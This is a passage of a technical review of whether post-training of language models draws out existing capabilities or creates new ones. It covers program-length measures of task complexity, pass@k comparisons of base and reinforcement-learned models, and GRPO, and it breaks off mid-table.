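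Soft prompts make the boundary even less clear. In the coin experiments, a trained soft prompt made a transformer with random, untrained weights predict the two-coin mixture nearly as well as possible, although its predictions soon got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in tuning. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove much more generally that a random single-layer attention network can approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth functions, given a suitable soft prompt for each one. The prompt makes the network imitate a standard statistical method that estimates a value by averaging known values at nearby points.

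An attention layer can do this despite the limitation that Petrov and colleagues found, because a long prefix offers many vectors and the input can determine which of them get the most attention. In practice, they observed that attention was spread over the prefix in nearly the same way whatever the input. But if a test allowed any prompt at all, even an untrained random network would count as having these capabilities. The prompt would contain almost everything specific to the function, so a test of what a base model can do has to limit how much the prompt supplies.

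## How much information a base model needs to reach a given score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure, in bits, how much information a prompt, a set of training examples or a change to the weights supplies. They look for the shortest program that makes a base model reach a given score, rather than asking whether the model has a capability.

### Task complexity

They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, the frequency of each input, and a rule for scoring answers. For school mathematics, the rule gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ is

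C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ },

the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ. The program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of school mathematics problems it would need to interpret English, plan a calculation and carry it out, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can also use a model's weights θ, which add nothing to its length, the complexity becomes

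C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Subtracting this from C(T_δ) gives I(T_δ; θ), the information that the model contains about the task.

The parcel firm's two ways of sorting show why both complexities matter. Adding up digits and taking a remainder needs one line of code, so its complexity is low with or without a language model. The arbitrary list of 100,000 parcel numbers needs about 200,000 bits with or without the model, because nothing in pretraining helps to predict it. The model contains almost no information about either task. School mathematics would be different if its complexity were huge without the model and small with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' version of the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks are complex by themselves, but that a short program can reach a good score on them once it can use a pretrained model.

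Task complexity extends Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No procedure can compute either quantity in general, so the team built working programs and measured their lengths. Because the shortest program cannot be longer than one already found, each measured length is an upper bound on task complexity, and the true value may be much lower.

### Turning prompts, examples and adapters into programs

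Supporters of the hypothesis have pointed to three kinds of evidence, which the paper calls views. On the data view, tuning is superficial because a few examples are enough, as in LIMA. On the parametric view, it is superficial because changing a small number of weights is enough, as with LoRA. On the inference-control view, the weights need not change at all, since a prompt like URIAL can do the job. Each view suggests a way to write a short program:

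| View | What the program does | What its length includes |
|---|---|---|
| Inference control | Unpacks a prompt and puts it before each question | The script and the compressed prompt |
| Data | Unpacks training examples and tunes the model on them before answering | The script and the compressed examples |
| Parameters | Attaches a trained adapter, such as LoRA, to the model | The script and the adapter's weights |

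The programs are Python scripts, and the information count covers only what ends up in the finished program. It excludes the model itself, standard software libraries, and the search for the program. For the instruction-following test IFEval, for example, the search used training answers that the team took from a fully post-trained model, Olmo 3 32B Thinking, keeping only the correct ones.

The base model also compresses the text. Arithmetic coding can store a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. A 150-token worked problem that averages 1 bit per token takes up about 19 bytes. A worked solution therefore takes fewer bits to encode with a model that already predicts such solutions well.

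Adapters take more bits. The team counts 16 bits for each trained number in an ordinary LoRA adapter. A rank-1 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trained numbers, or about 131,000 bits (16 kilobytes). The team also uses Bayesian-LoRA, which learns how many numbers to keep and how precisely to store them.

### Scores from very short programs

The experiments used three open base models: SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and two versions of Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion weights). With an empty prompt, they solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's GSM8K score to 72.2%. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits (499 bytes) raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

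Most of those bits are probably code. Prompts gave most of the best results at the shortest lengths, and the prompting script alone takes 3,704 bits. If both programs used a prompt, the mathematics prompt compressed to 654 bits (82 bytes) and the translation prompt to 288 bits (36 bytes). Totals this small depend on how length is counted. The paper proves that changing the programming language alters every length by at most a fixed constant, but a constant of a few thousand bits would be as large as these whole programs.

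Training on a subset of the data worked best for medium-length programs, and adapters worked best for the longest. Scores improved much more slowly as programs got longer. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, which the paper gives as the size of one ImageNet image. That program was about 275 times as long as the 545-byte one and scored 6 points higher. Much longer programs brought no substantial further gain.

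Switching to a better base model saved far more bits than improving the program did. The best program for Olmo 3 7B scored 67.6% on GSM8K and took about 5 million bits. Olmo 3 32B exceeded that score with 4,358 bits. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern for reasoning. Tuning on 29 written-out solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse. All three Qwen models were already instruction-tuned, so the result concerns further tuning, not the step from a base model.

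The 72.2% score is good evidence of elicitation. Half a kilobyte, mostly code, cannot contain a method for solving most school mathematics problems, so the method must have come from the base model. But the result does not show whether the remaining problems need a better method or only a better program.

### How loose the upper bounds are

Other experiments suggest that much shorter programs exist, especially for adapters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much an adapter can store by training it on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits that no model could predict. If the trained model could encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 604. At best, LoRA adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained number. Counting 16 bits for each number therefore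 probably overstates the useful information in an adapter by a factor of about five to eight, although the measurement does not show how to compress one.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* directly reduced the number of trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters are 1,600 bits. These figures are also upper bounds on the information needed.

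The score that an adapter of a given size reaches also depends on how it is trained. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built an adapter that recombines the main components of a model's existing weight matrices in fixed random ways. Training sets only the strength of each recombination, and layers can share these values. With 13 trained values, or 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised training of an adapter of the same size reached only 83%. The adapter could therefore hold a better update than supervised training found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used supervised training for all of their adapters.

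Morris and colleagues started from a tuned model, and part of its gain may reflect a low starting score. In their second set of tests, which used a baseline from another team's evaluation, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after 13 parameters were trained. But its average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. Training a few bytes of parameters can evidently bring out much more than answer formatting.

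Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried to beat their own results with a hybrid program. It trained on a small subset of examples and stored a few extra numbers that adjusted the effect of each batch. The hybrid did no better than the existing programs. The researchers say it is unclear whether those programs were already close to the shortest possible or the hybrid was a poor idea.

### Before and after post-training

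The team repeated the search on randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. On IFEval, the scores were 26.6% with random weights and 68.5% after pretraining. The 26.6% looks like chance, because meaningless text can satisfy a rule such as avoiding commas.

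Tan and colleagues found that an adapter could store as much on a frozen network with random weights as on a pretrained one, once training could adjust the scale of the network's output scores. This suggests that pretraining reduces the information needed by giving a short program something useful to call on, which a random network lacks, rather than by increasing the adapter's storage capacity.

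Post-training greatly shortened the programs needed. Before it, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best GSM8K score and one of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. Afterwards, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly changed either score. The paper interprets this as a precise version of the idea that post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

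A shorter program after tuning does not by itself show that tuning elicited an existing capability. Suppose the parcel firm tunes a model until it has memorised the arbitrary list of depots. Before tuning, a program needs about 200,000 bits to sort every parcel correctly, and afterwards it needs little more than the request. The complexity falls sharply even though the model has learned something entirely new. Tuning moves bits from the program into the weights whether it elicits an old capability or teaches a new one. To distinguish the two, researchers would also need to know how complex the task is without the model, which the authors say they cannot estimate directly.

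The paper notes that the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the effect. As a check, it also reports the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, an entailment dataset, but draws no conclusion from those curves.

### Whether a higher maximum is a new capability

Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Nothing the researchers tried on the pretrained model, whether prompts, training examples, adapters or full fine-tuning, scored above 58.4% on GSM8K. This looks like evidence that post-training created new capabilities.

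But the maximum is only the best score that the search found. SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off at 58.4%, with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. The model has about 3 billion weights, which take up 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits at 16 bits each. A 6.2-gigabyte program could therefore contain all the post-trained weights and score 82.8%. The 58.4% limit came from the team's training data and methods, and does not apply to every program of that length.

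The 58.4% score also requires far less than 6.2 gigabytes. The whole GSM8K training set compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program about 1,600 times shorter could therefore store that data and recreate the same weights by repeating the tuning run exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this argument against BitDelta, a method by Liu and colleagues (2024) that compresses the changes from fine-tuning to about 1 bit per weight. They point out that the training data is much smaller than even this compressed update. The same reasoning weakens their statement that reaching a pretrained model's best performance can require gigabytes.

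The comparison also covers more than post-training, because the "pretrained" checkpoints come from the end of the first stage of pretraining. SmolLM3 trained on 8 trillion tokens in that stage, then on another 3.2 trillion in midtraining and long-context training before post-training began. For Olmo 3 7B, the first stage used 5.93 trillion tokens and the later stages added 150 billion. Some of SmolLM3's 24-point gain may therefore have come from the additional pretraining, and some may have come from practice on GSM8K problems. Repeating the search on the checkpoint saved just before post-training would isolate the effect of the additional pretraining.

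Under this definition, even a clean comparison would not settle whether instruction tuning adds capabilities, because some program always raises the base model to the higher score, even if that program has to contain the tuned model. Saying that tuning creates a capability would then have to mean that every such program is long, and upper bounds on program length cannot establish that.

### The replies to two critics

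Raghavendra and colleagues objected that accuracy in mathematics keeps rising with more tuning examples, whereas a superficial change should reach its best score after only a few. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that the hypothesis does not require a superficial change to reach the best score. Their definition specifies a target score δ, and a task may require any amount of information to reach a very high one. For example, they note that Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with an image-sized program but may need considerably more information to score much higher.

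Converting the earlier study's examples into bits makes the disagreement look smaller. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on MetaMath, an extended version of the GSM8K training data with 395,000 examples, which comes to about 76 bits per example after compression. At that rate, Raghavendra and colleagues' largest set of 7,500 mathematics problems would take up about 570,000 bits, or 71 kilobytes. The original problems probably compress less well, but even at three times as many bits per example, they would take up only about 210 kilobytes. Llama-3-8B's accuracy kept rising as the number of examples increased to 7,500. The improvement was large and the amount of information was small, so both teams' descriptions are correct.

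The reply is therefore fair about whether a few examples should be enough for the best score. It does not address the other findings, that reasoning errors kept falling after format errors had levelled off and that tuning taught a model about recent news. A program could supply the 100 news facts in very few bits, but this would show only that 100 facts are not much information.

The second reply concerns *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, which counted knowledge as superficial only if adjusting the output layer could reproduce it, and found such knowledge insufficient for mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, which produced longer programs and lower scores than their other methods. They see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a single linear layer can extract.

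They are right that an output layer uses bits inefficiently. In Llama-2 7B it takes up about 262 megabytes at 16 bits per entry, while a prompt of under a kilobyte can affect the computation in every layer. But the two studies use "superficial" differently. One means that the change contains little information, and the other that it alters only the choice of words and not how the model processes the text. A short prompt can be superficial in the first sense but not the second. The reply shows that an output layer's failure doesn't mean the model needs much information, but it doesn't refute the finding that tuning for mathematics changes something deeper than word choice.

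The experiment also did not repeat the original exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe their version as fine-tuning, whereas the original team had the output layer imitate the tuned model, to keep it from learning anything from outside data that the tuned model had not learned. With imitation, the adjusted model came very close to the tuned one over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, but a clear difference remained at later positions. This supports their distinction between style and deeper processing, regardless of how many bits each involves.

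### Testing a hypothesis without a threshold

The paper's definition requires a "relatively small" program and a "relatively high" score. It sets no value for either, on the grounds that there is no principled way to choose one, and the paper instead reports the whole trade-off between length and score. This makes the hypothesis easy to support and very hard to refute. A short program that scores well supports it, but a failed search is only weak evidence against it, because a better search might succeed. The hypothesis also claims only that "many" tasks have such programs, so a few exceptions would not contradict it.

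Specific versions of the claim are testable. For example, someone could predict in advance that a 10-kilobyte program will get a certain base model to 75% on a new mathematics test. Finding such a program would confirm the prediction. Failing to find one after a thorough search would be evidence against it, but not proof.

For tasks built from random data, it is possible to prove a lower bound on the information a base model needs. There are 2^200,000 ways to assign 100,000 parcels to four depots, but fewer than 2^199,980 programs shorter than 199,980 bits. If someone draws an assignment at random after pretraining, the chance that any program that short reproduces it is below one in a million. A tuned model that reproduces the assignment must therefore have acquired almost all of it in tuning. No comparable lower bound exists for school mathematics, because the patterns a program could exploit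 are unknown.

Another approach avoids the threshold by looking at how quickly a model learns. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how much worse the model did on each training example, before learning from it, than the final model does on new ones:

EDL = Σ_i (ℓ_i − L_test).

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_test is the final model's average loss on unseen examples. Suppose two models both start with a loss of 8 bits per answer and end at 1 bit. The first has a loss of 8 bits on the first answer, 3 on the second and 1 on each one after that, so its EDL is 7 + 2 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over 700 examples, so its EDL is about 7 × 700 / 2 = 2,450 bits. Comparing scores before and after tuning would not distinguish the two models, even though the first seems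 to have needed only a hint and the second seems to have needed teaching.

EDL also excludes information that doesn't help on new examples. A program that stores training problems is longer because it must include their names and prices, whereas EDL subtracts L_test, which removes the part of each answer that stays unpredictable. With random labels, EDL is close to zero because memorising them doesn't help with new cases. Donoway and colleagues also show in simplified models that learning the answer format causes an early burst of improvement, separate from learning a capability later. This distinction could help with tasks such as QNLI, where a model may learn both the format and the capability in the same tuning run.

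*Bits That Count* applied the measure to language models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and instruction following. Eliciting an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its maximum performance. In the paper's controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge. Because the gap is so large, researchers can sort clear cases into elicitation or teaching without agreeing on an exact limit.

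Intermediate cases will be hard to classify, and EDL depends on the training settings. With a very low learning rate, a model could take thousands of examples to show something it could have shown after two, which would give it a high EDL. A low EDL is therefore stronger evidence of elicitation than a high EDL is of teaching, unless the researchers have tried to make the model learn as fast as it can.

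## Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling from the base model

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a model learns only from its own attempts, so it must produce a correct solution before training can make that solution more likely. Researchers have therefore asked whether this method adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. To test what the base model could already do, they usually sample many answers from it instead of putting examples in its prompt.

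### Pass@k and how to estimate it

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard estimator is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct one:

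pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of ten answers are correct, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain no correct answer. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula would give only 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the standard estimator is right on average.

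The number of attempts can change whether a base model or the same model after reinforcement learning solves more problems. Suppose the base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a test. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. The trained model will probably solve more problems with one attempt at each, but the base model will probably solve more with hundreds of attempts.

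| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Reward-trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 2 | 4% | 79% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The reward-trained model is the better choice for anyone who needs a single answer. But training did not enable it to solve any problem that the base model could not solve with repeated sampling, and it can no longer solve a fifth of the problems that the base model could.

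### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The same reversal happens in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion weights with versions that another team had trained by rewarding correct answers. They drew 128 to 1,024 answers per problem on six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024 (a set of 30 hard competition problems). The reward-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

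The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it at several stages. These are the scores in per cent:

| Model | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out olympiad problems: pass@1 | Held-out olympiad problems: pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | MATH500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
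| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training quadrupled first-attempt accuracy on the training problems, while pass@256 slowly fell. On the 821 held-out olympiad problems, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%, a difference of about 43 problems.

Yue and colleagues write that base models consistently surpass reward-trained ones at large k, but their results are a little more mixed. After 150 steps, the trained model was 1 point ahead on MATH500 at k = 256. Models trained with three of the six algorithms they compared also scored marginally above the base model on the held-out problems. The results support the more cautious conclusion that this training added almost nothing at large k and that continuing it reduced the number of problems the model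 could solve with repeated sampling.

On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The pattern was similar in programming and visual mathematics, but those experiments started from models that had already been tuned, so they do not compare a base model with a reward-trained one.

The team then asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is low when a model assigns the text high probability. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. This is weak evidence, both because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average. In a 1,000-token solution, a single step with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model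 raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. A solution can therefore have low perplexity and still depend on a step that the base model would almost never take.

Supervised tuning, unlike reinforcement learning, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k tested. The tuned model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on long solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek R1, a procedure called distillation. Yue and colleagues liken distillation to instruction tuning with longer responses, and conclude that it can introduce reasoning patterns the base model lacked. Their evidence that reinforcement learning adds little therefore does not extend to instruction tuning, which can also use text the model did not generate.

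### Why failed attempts teach nothing

The training algorithm helps to explain the difference. Most of these models use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. Answer i, with reward r_i, gets the score

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one answer out of eight is correct and gets a reward of 1, its score is about 2.65 and the other seven score about −0.38 each. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the problem has no effect on the model.

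Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing to training, even though the model has the most to learn from them. A model with a 2% chance of success will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time. With a one-in-a-million chance, it will almost never receive a reward. It might still improve on such a problem by learning a useful method from easier ones, so the algorithm does not make new abilities impossible.

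### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and a large k gives it many chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once.

To check whether the base model was guessing correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. They repeated the check on AIME 2024 after removing problems that seemed easy to guess. Of the remaining hard problems, the base model had valid solutions for five of six and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses evidently did not explain most of the base model's success on these problems, but the AIME check covered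 very few problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked far more solutions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its reward-trained version, and counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. They used an 8B reasoning model to judge each solution several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found for the same pair of models, but the reward-trained model kept a clear lead on the stricter measure at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

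On two easier benchmarks, MATH500 and AMC23, the stricter measure made less difference because the base model could solve most problems properly within a few attempts. On Minerva, the reward-trained model showed no improvement. The judge also adds uncertainty, because Wen and colleagues required complete reasoning, and a judge trained to write long solutions might reject a sound but short one from the base model. They confirmed some of the judge's decisions on the hardest problems by hand.

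Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover there as in mathematics. But Wen and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who reported significant gains in pass@k at up to 1,024 samples and a persistent lead on recent programming problems. Lucky guesses therefore cannot explain all the disagreement between studies.

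Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though it rewards only the final answer. Suppose valid reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and that 10% of a model's attempts are valid. The average reward is 0.27. Valid attempts get an average score of about +1.42 and faulty ones about −0.16, so training makes valid reasoning more common. The proof assumes that some of the sampled answers succeed. It therefore explains how training can elicit a rare ability more reliably, but not how a model acquires reasoning it never produces.

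### Longer training and a little outside text

The runs in the table lasted 450 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could surpass the base model. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims that it can. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model could fully explore.

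NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one such long run. The team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using roughly 16,000 GPU hours. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which the team periodically replaced with a more recent version so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These scores do not show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. The starting model had also already been distilled, meaning it was trained on a stronger model's solutions.

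Outside text can help even in small amounts. Cai and colleagues used a small supervised dataset to extend the range of problems that models can solve, which *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes as still difficult without an extensive dataset. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solved. They then tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, applied GRPO, and repeated the procedure for three rounds. Across five starting models of 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

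The combined procedure gave the models new capabilities, as judged by the sampling test. The teacher's solutions are a likely source, but they covered only about 60 problems and could not have contained a method for every problem the models newly solved. So little text would suggest, under the program-length measure, that the procedure drew out capabilities the models already had. Most of the five starting models had also been tuned already.

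An experiment with a much smaller model suggests that the supervised examples need not even be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, used OLMo-2-1B, a base model that solved 22% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt. They measured pass@2 after different kinds of training:

| Supervised tuning before reinforcement learning | GSM8K, pass@2 after reinforcement learning |
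|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight short sums with wrong answers | 69.3% |

One of the wrong examples gives 655 + 115 as 26. Eight examples like this can teach a model the format of a question, a calculation and an answer, but not school mathematics. Supervised tuning must have prepared the model so that reinforcement learning could make better use of what it already knew. Since the comparison allowed only two attempts, it does not show whether the base model could have solved the additional problems with more attempts.

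### Agents and larger models

Most of these experiments involve models that answer a problem in one go. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that new abilities are more likely when a model can search for information and act on what it finds. For example, to name the nationality of a film's director, the model must find out who the director was and then search for that person, and repeating the first search cannot replace the second.

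In one study, researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised tuning on model solutions. They then gave the starting model and both trained versions 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two linked searches, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The starting model solved 77 questions at least once, the supervised version 73 and the reinforcement learning version 81.

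After reinforcement learning, the model could solve five more questions but lost one it had solved before. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the model gained three and lost three, so we should expect a few changes in either direction. The difference between the two training methods is better supported, since the reward-trained model solved nine questions that the supervised one could not and failed only one that the supervised one solved. Zhai and colleagues also conclude that training shifted the model towards strategies it already had and improved its use of the retrieved text, which sounds closer to elicitation than their claim of a wider capability boundary suggests.

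*KARL* (2026) reports a search agent based on GLM 4.5 Air, a considerably larger model. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the starting model's best in 16. The team takes this as evidence that the agent learned something beyond what the starting model knew. But in the invented example above, the base model can solve every problem and still reaches only 28% in 16 attempts, while the reward-trained model reaches 79% in two. Sixteen attempts are therefore too few to tell whether training taught the agent something new or made it more likely to find solutions the starting model could already produce.

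*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, and concludes that such training does not expand what a model can do. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so if the test had only 30 problems, the decline amounts to one problem. The evidence from larger models therefore does not yet show whether the findings from 7B models apply to them.

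### Drawing the line by what a model can reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation and creation independently of the training method. They define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Making behaviour inside this set more reliable is elicitation, and extending the set is creation. They reject the common view that supervised tuning can only imitate while reinforcement learning discovers.

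Their argument starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which seeks a high expected reward R but penalises divergence from the base model p₀:

maximise E_q[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀),

where q is the trained model's distribution over responses y to a prompt x, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q is

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

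where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective has the same form as free energy in physics, with negative reward in the place of energy, so Li and Liu call this a free-energy view.

Training of this kind multiplies the probabilities that the base model already assigns. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of about 22,000. Ideal training would then raise a 2% success rate to 99.8%, but it would raise a one-in-a-trillion chance to only about two in 100 million. A very large improvement can therefore come entirely from behaviour that the base model already showed occasionally.

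Supervised tuning fits the same framework, with training examples in place of the reward. If the base model already gives similar responses, tuning makes them more frequent. If a stronger model or a search program wrote the examples, tuning may add behaviour that the base model would almost never produce. Describing tuning as reweighting stops being accurate as the base model's probability of giving a response approaches zero. The distilled model in the experiments by Yue and colleagues is a plausible example of supervised tuning adding a capability.

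Li and Liu distinguish four situations, according to how easily the base model reaches the behaviour:

- It produces the behaviour in ordinary use, and training makes it more consistent.
- It produces the behaviour rarely, but often enough to appear in repeated sampling.
- The behaviour requires a chain of unlikely steps, which a search procedure, a tool or rewards for intermediate steps might help it complete.
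- The behaviour is entirely out of reach without new information or a different learning process.

Only the first two are clearly elicitation. Improvement in the third depends on changing how the model generates its attempts, so Li and Liu credit the whole system rather than the reward alone.

The paper makes an argument but reports no experiments, and its definition leaves much to the judgment of the person applying it. A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so what counts as accessible support always depends on how many samples are drawn. A solution that appears once in 5,000 attempts will probably be missed in 50 samples but found in 50,000. Li and Liu accept this and ask researchers to state the conditions behind a claim.

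The formula also applies only to training with a penalty for leaving the base model. Yue and colleagues removed that penalty from their main runs, and the NVIDIA team repeatedly changed the reference model. In both cases, the limit comes more from which answers the model samples than from β.

The definition can also misclassify new knowledge. Memorising the arbitrary list of parcel depots would count as elicitation if we judged each parcel separately, because a base model can easily name any of the four depots. The definition works better for long solutions, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance.

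### Combining known skills

A model might be able to do every step of a task but never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that tested whether reinforcement learning can teach models to combine steps. The researchers first trained models on separate functions such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). With reinforcement learning, the models learned the combination and could apply what they had learned about combining functions in new settings. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than repeat complete solutions that were already common.

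Qu therefore proposes measuring, before training, how often the model produces a complete correct solution in a feasible number of samples, and how well it performs each component skill when a prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the next operation. The component-skill score is that of the weakest component, so a model that performs three necessary steps correctly 99%, 95% and 40% of the time scores 40%.

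If both measurements are high, reinforcement learning should mainly make existing solutions more reliable. If the model has the components but rarely completes a solution, it has trouble combining them, and successful reinforcement learning should raise pass@k at large k as well as pass@1. If the model lacks a component, it probably needs further supervised training or midtraining before reinforcement learning.

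Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48215 gives 82154 and then 12154. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu first gave three small models different supervised training, then trained them all with the same GRPO procedure. These are their pass@64 scores in per cent on 150 held-out problems, before and after reinforcement learning:

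| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
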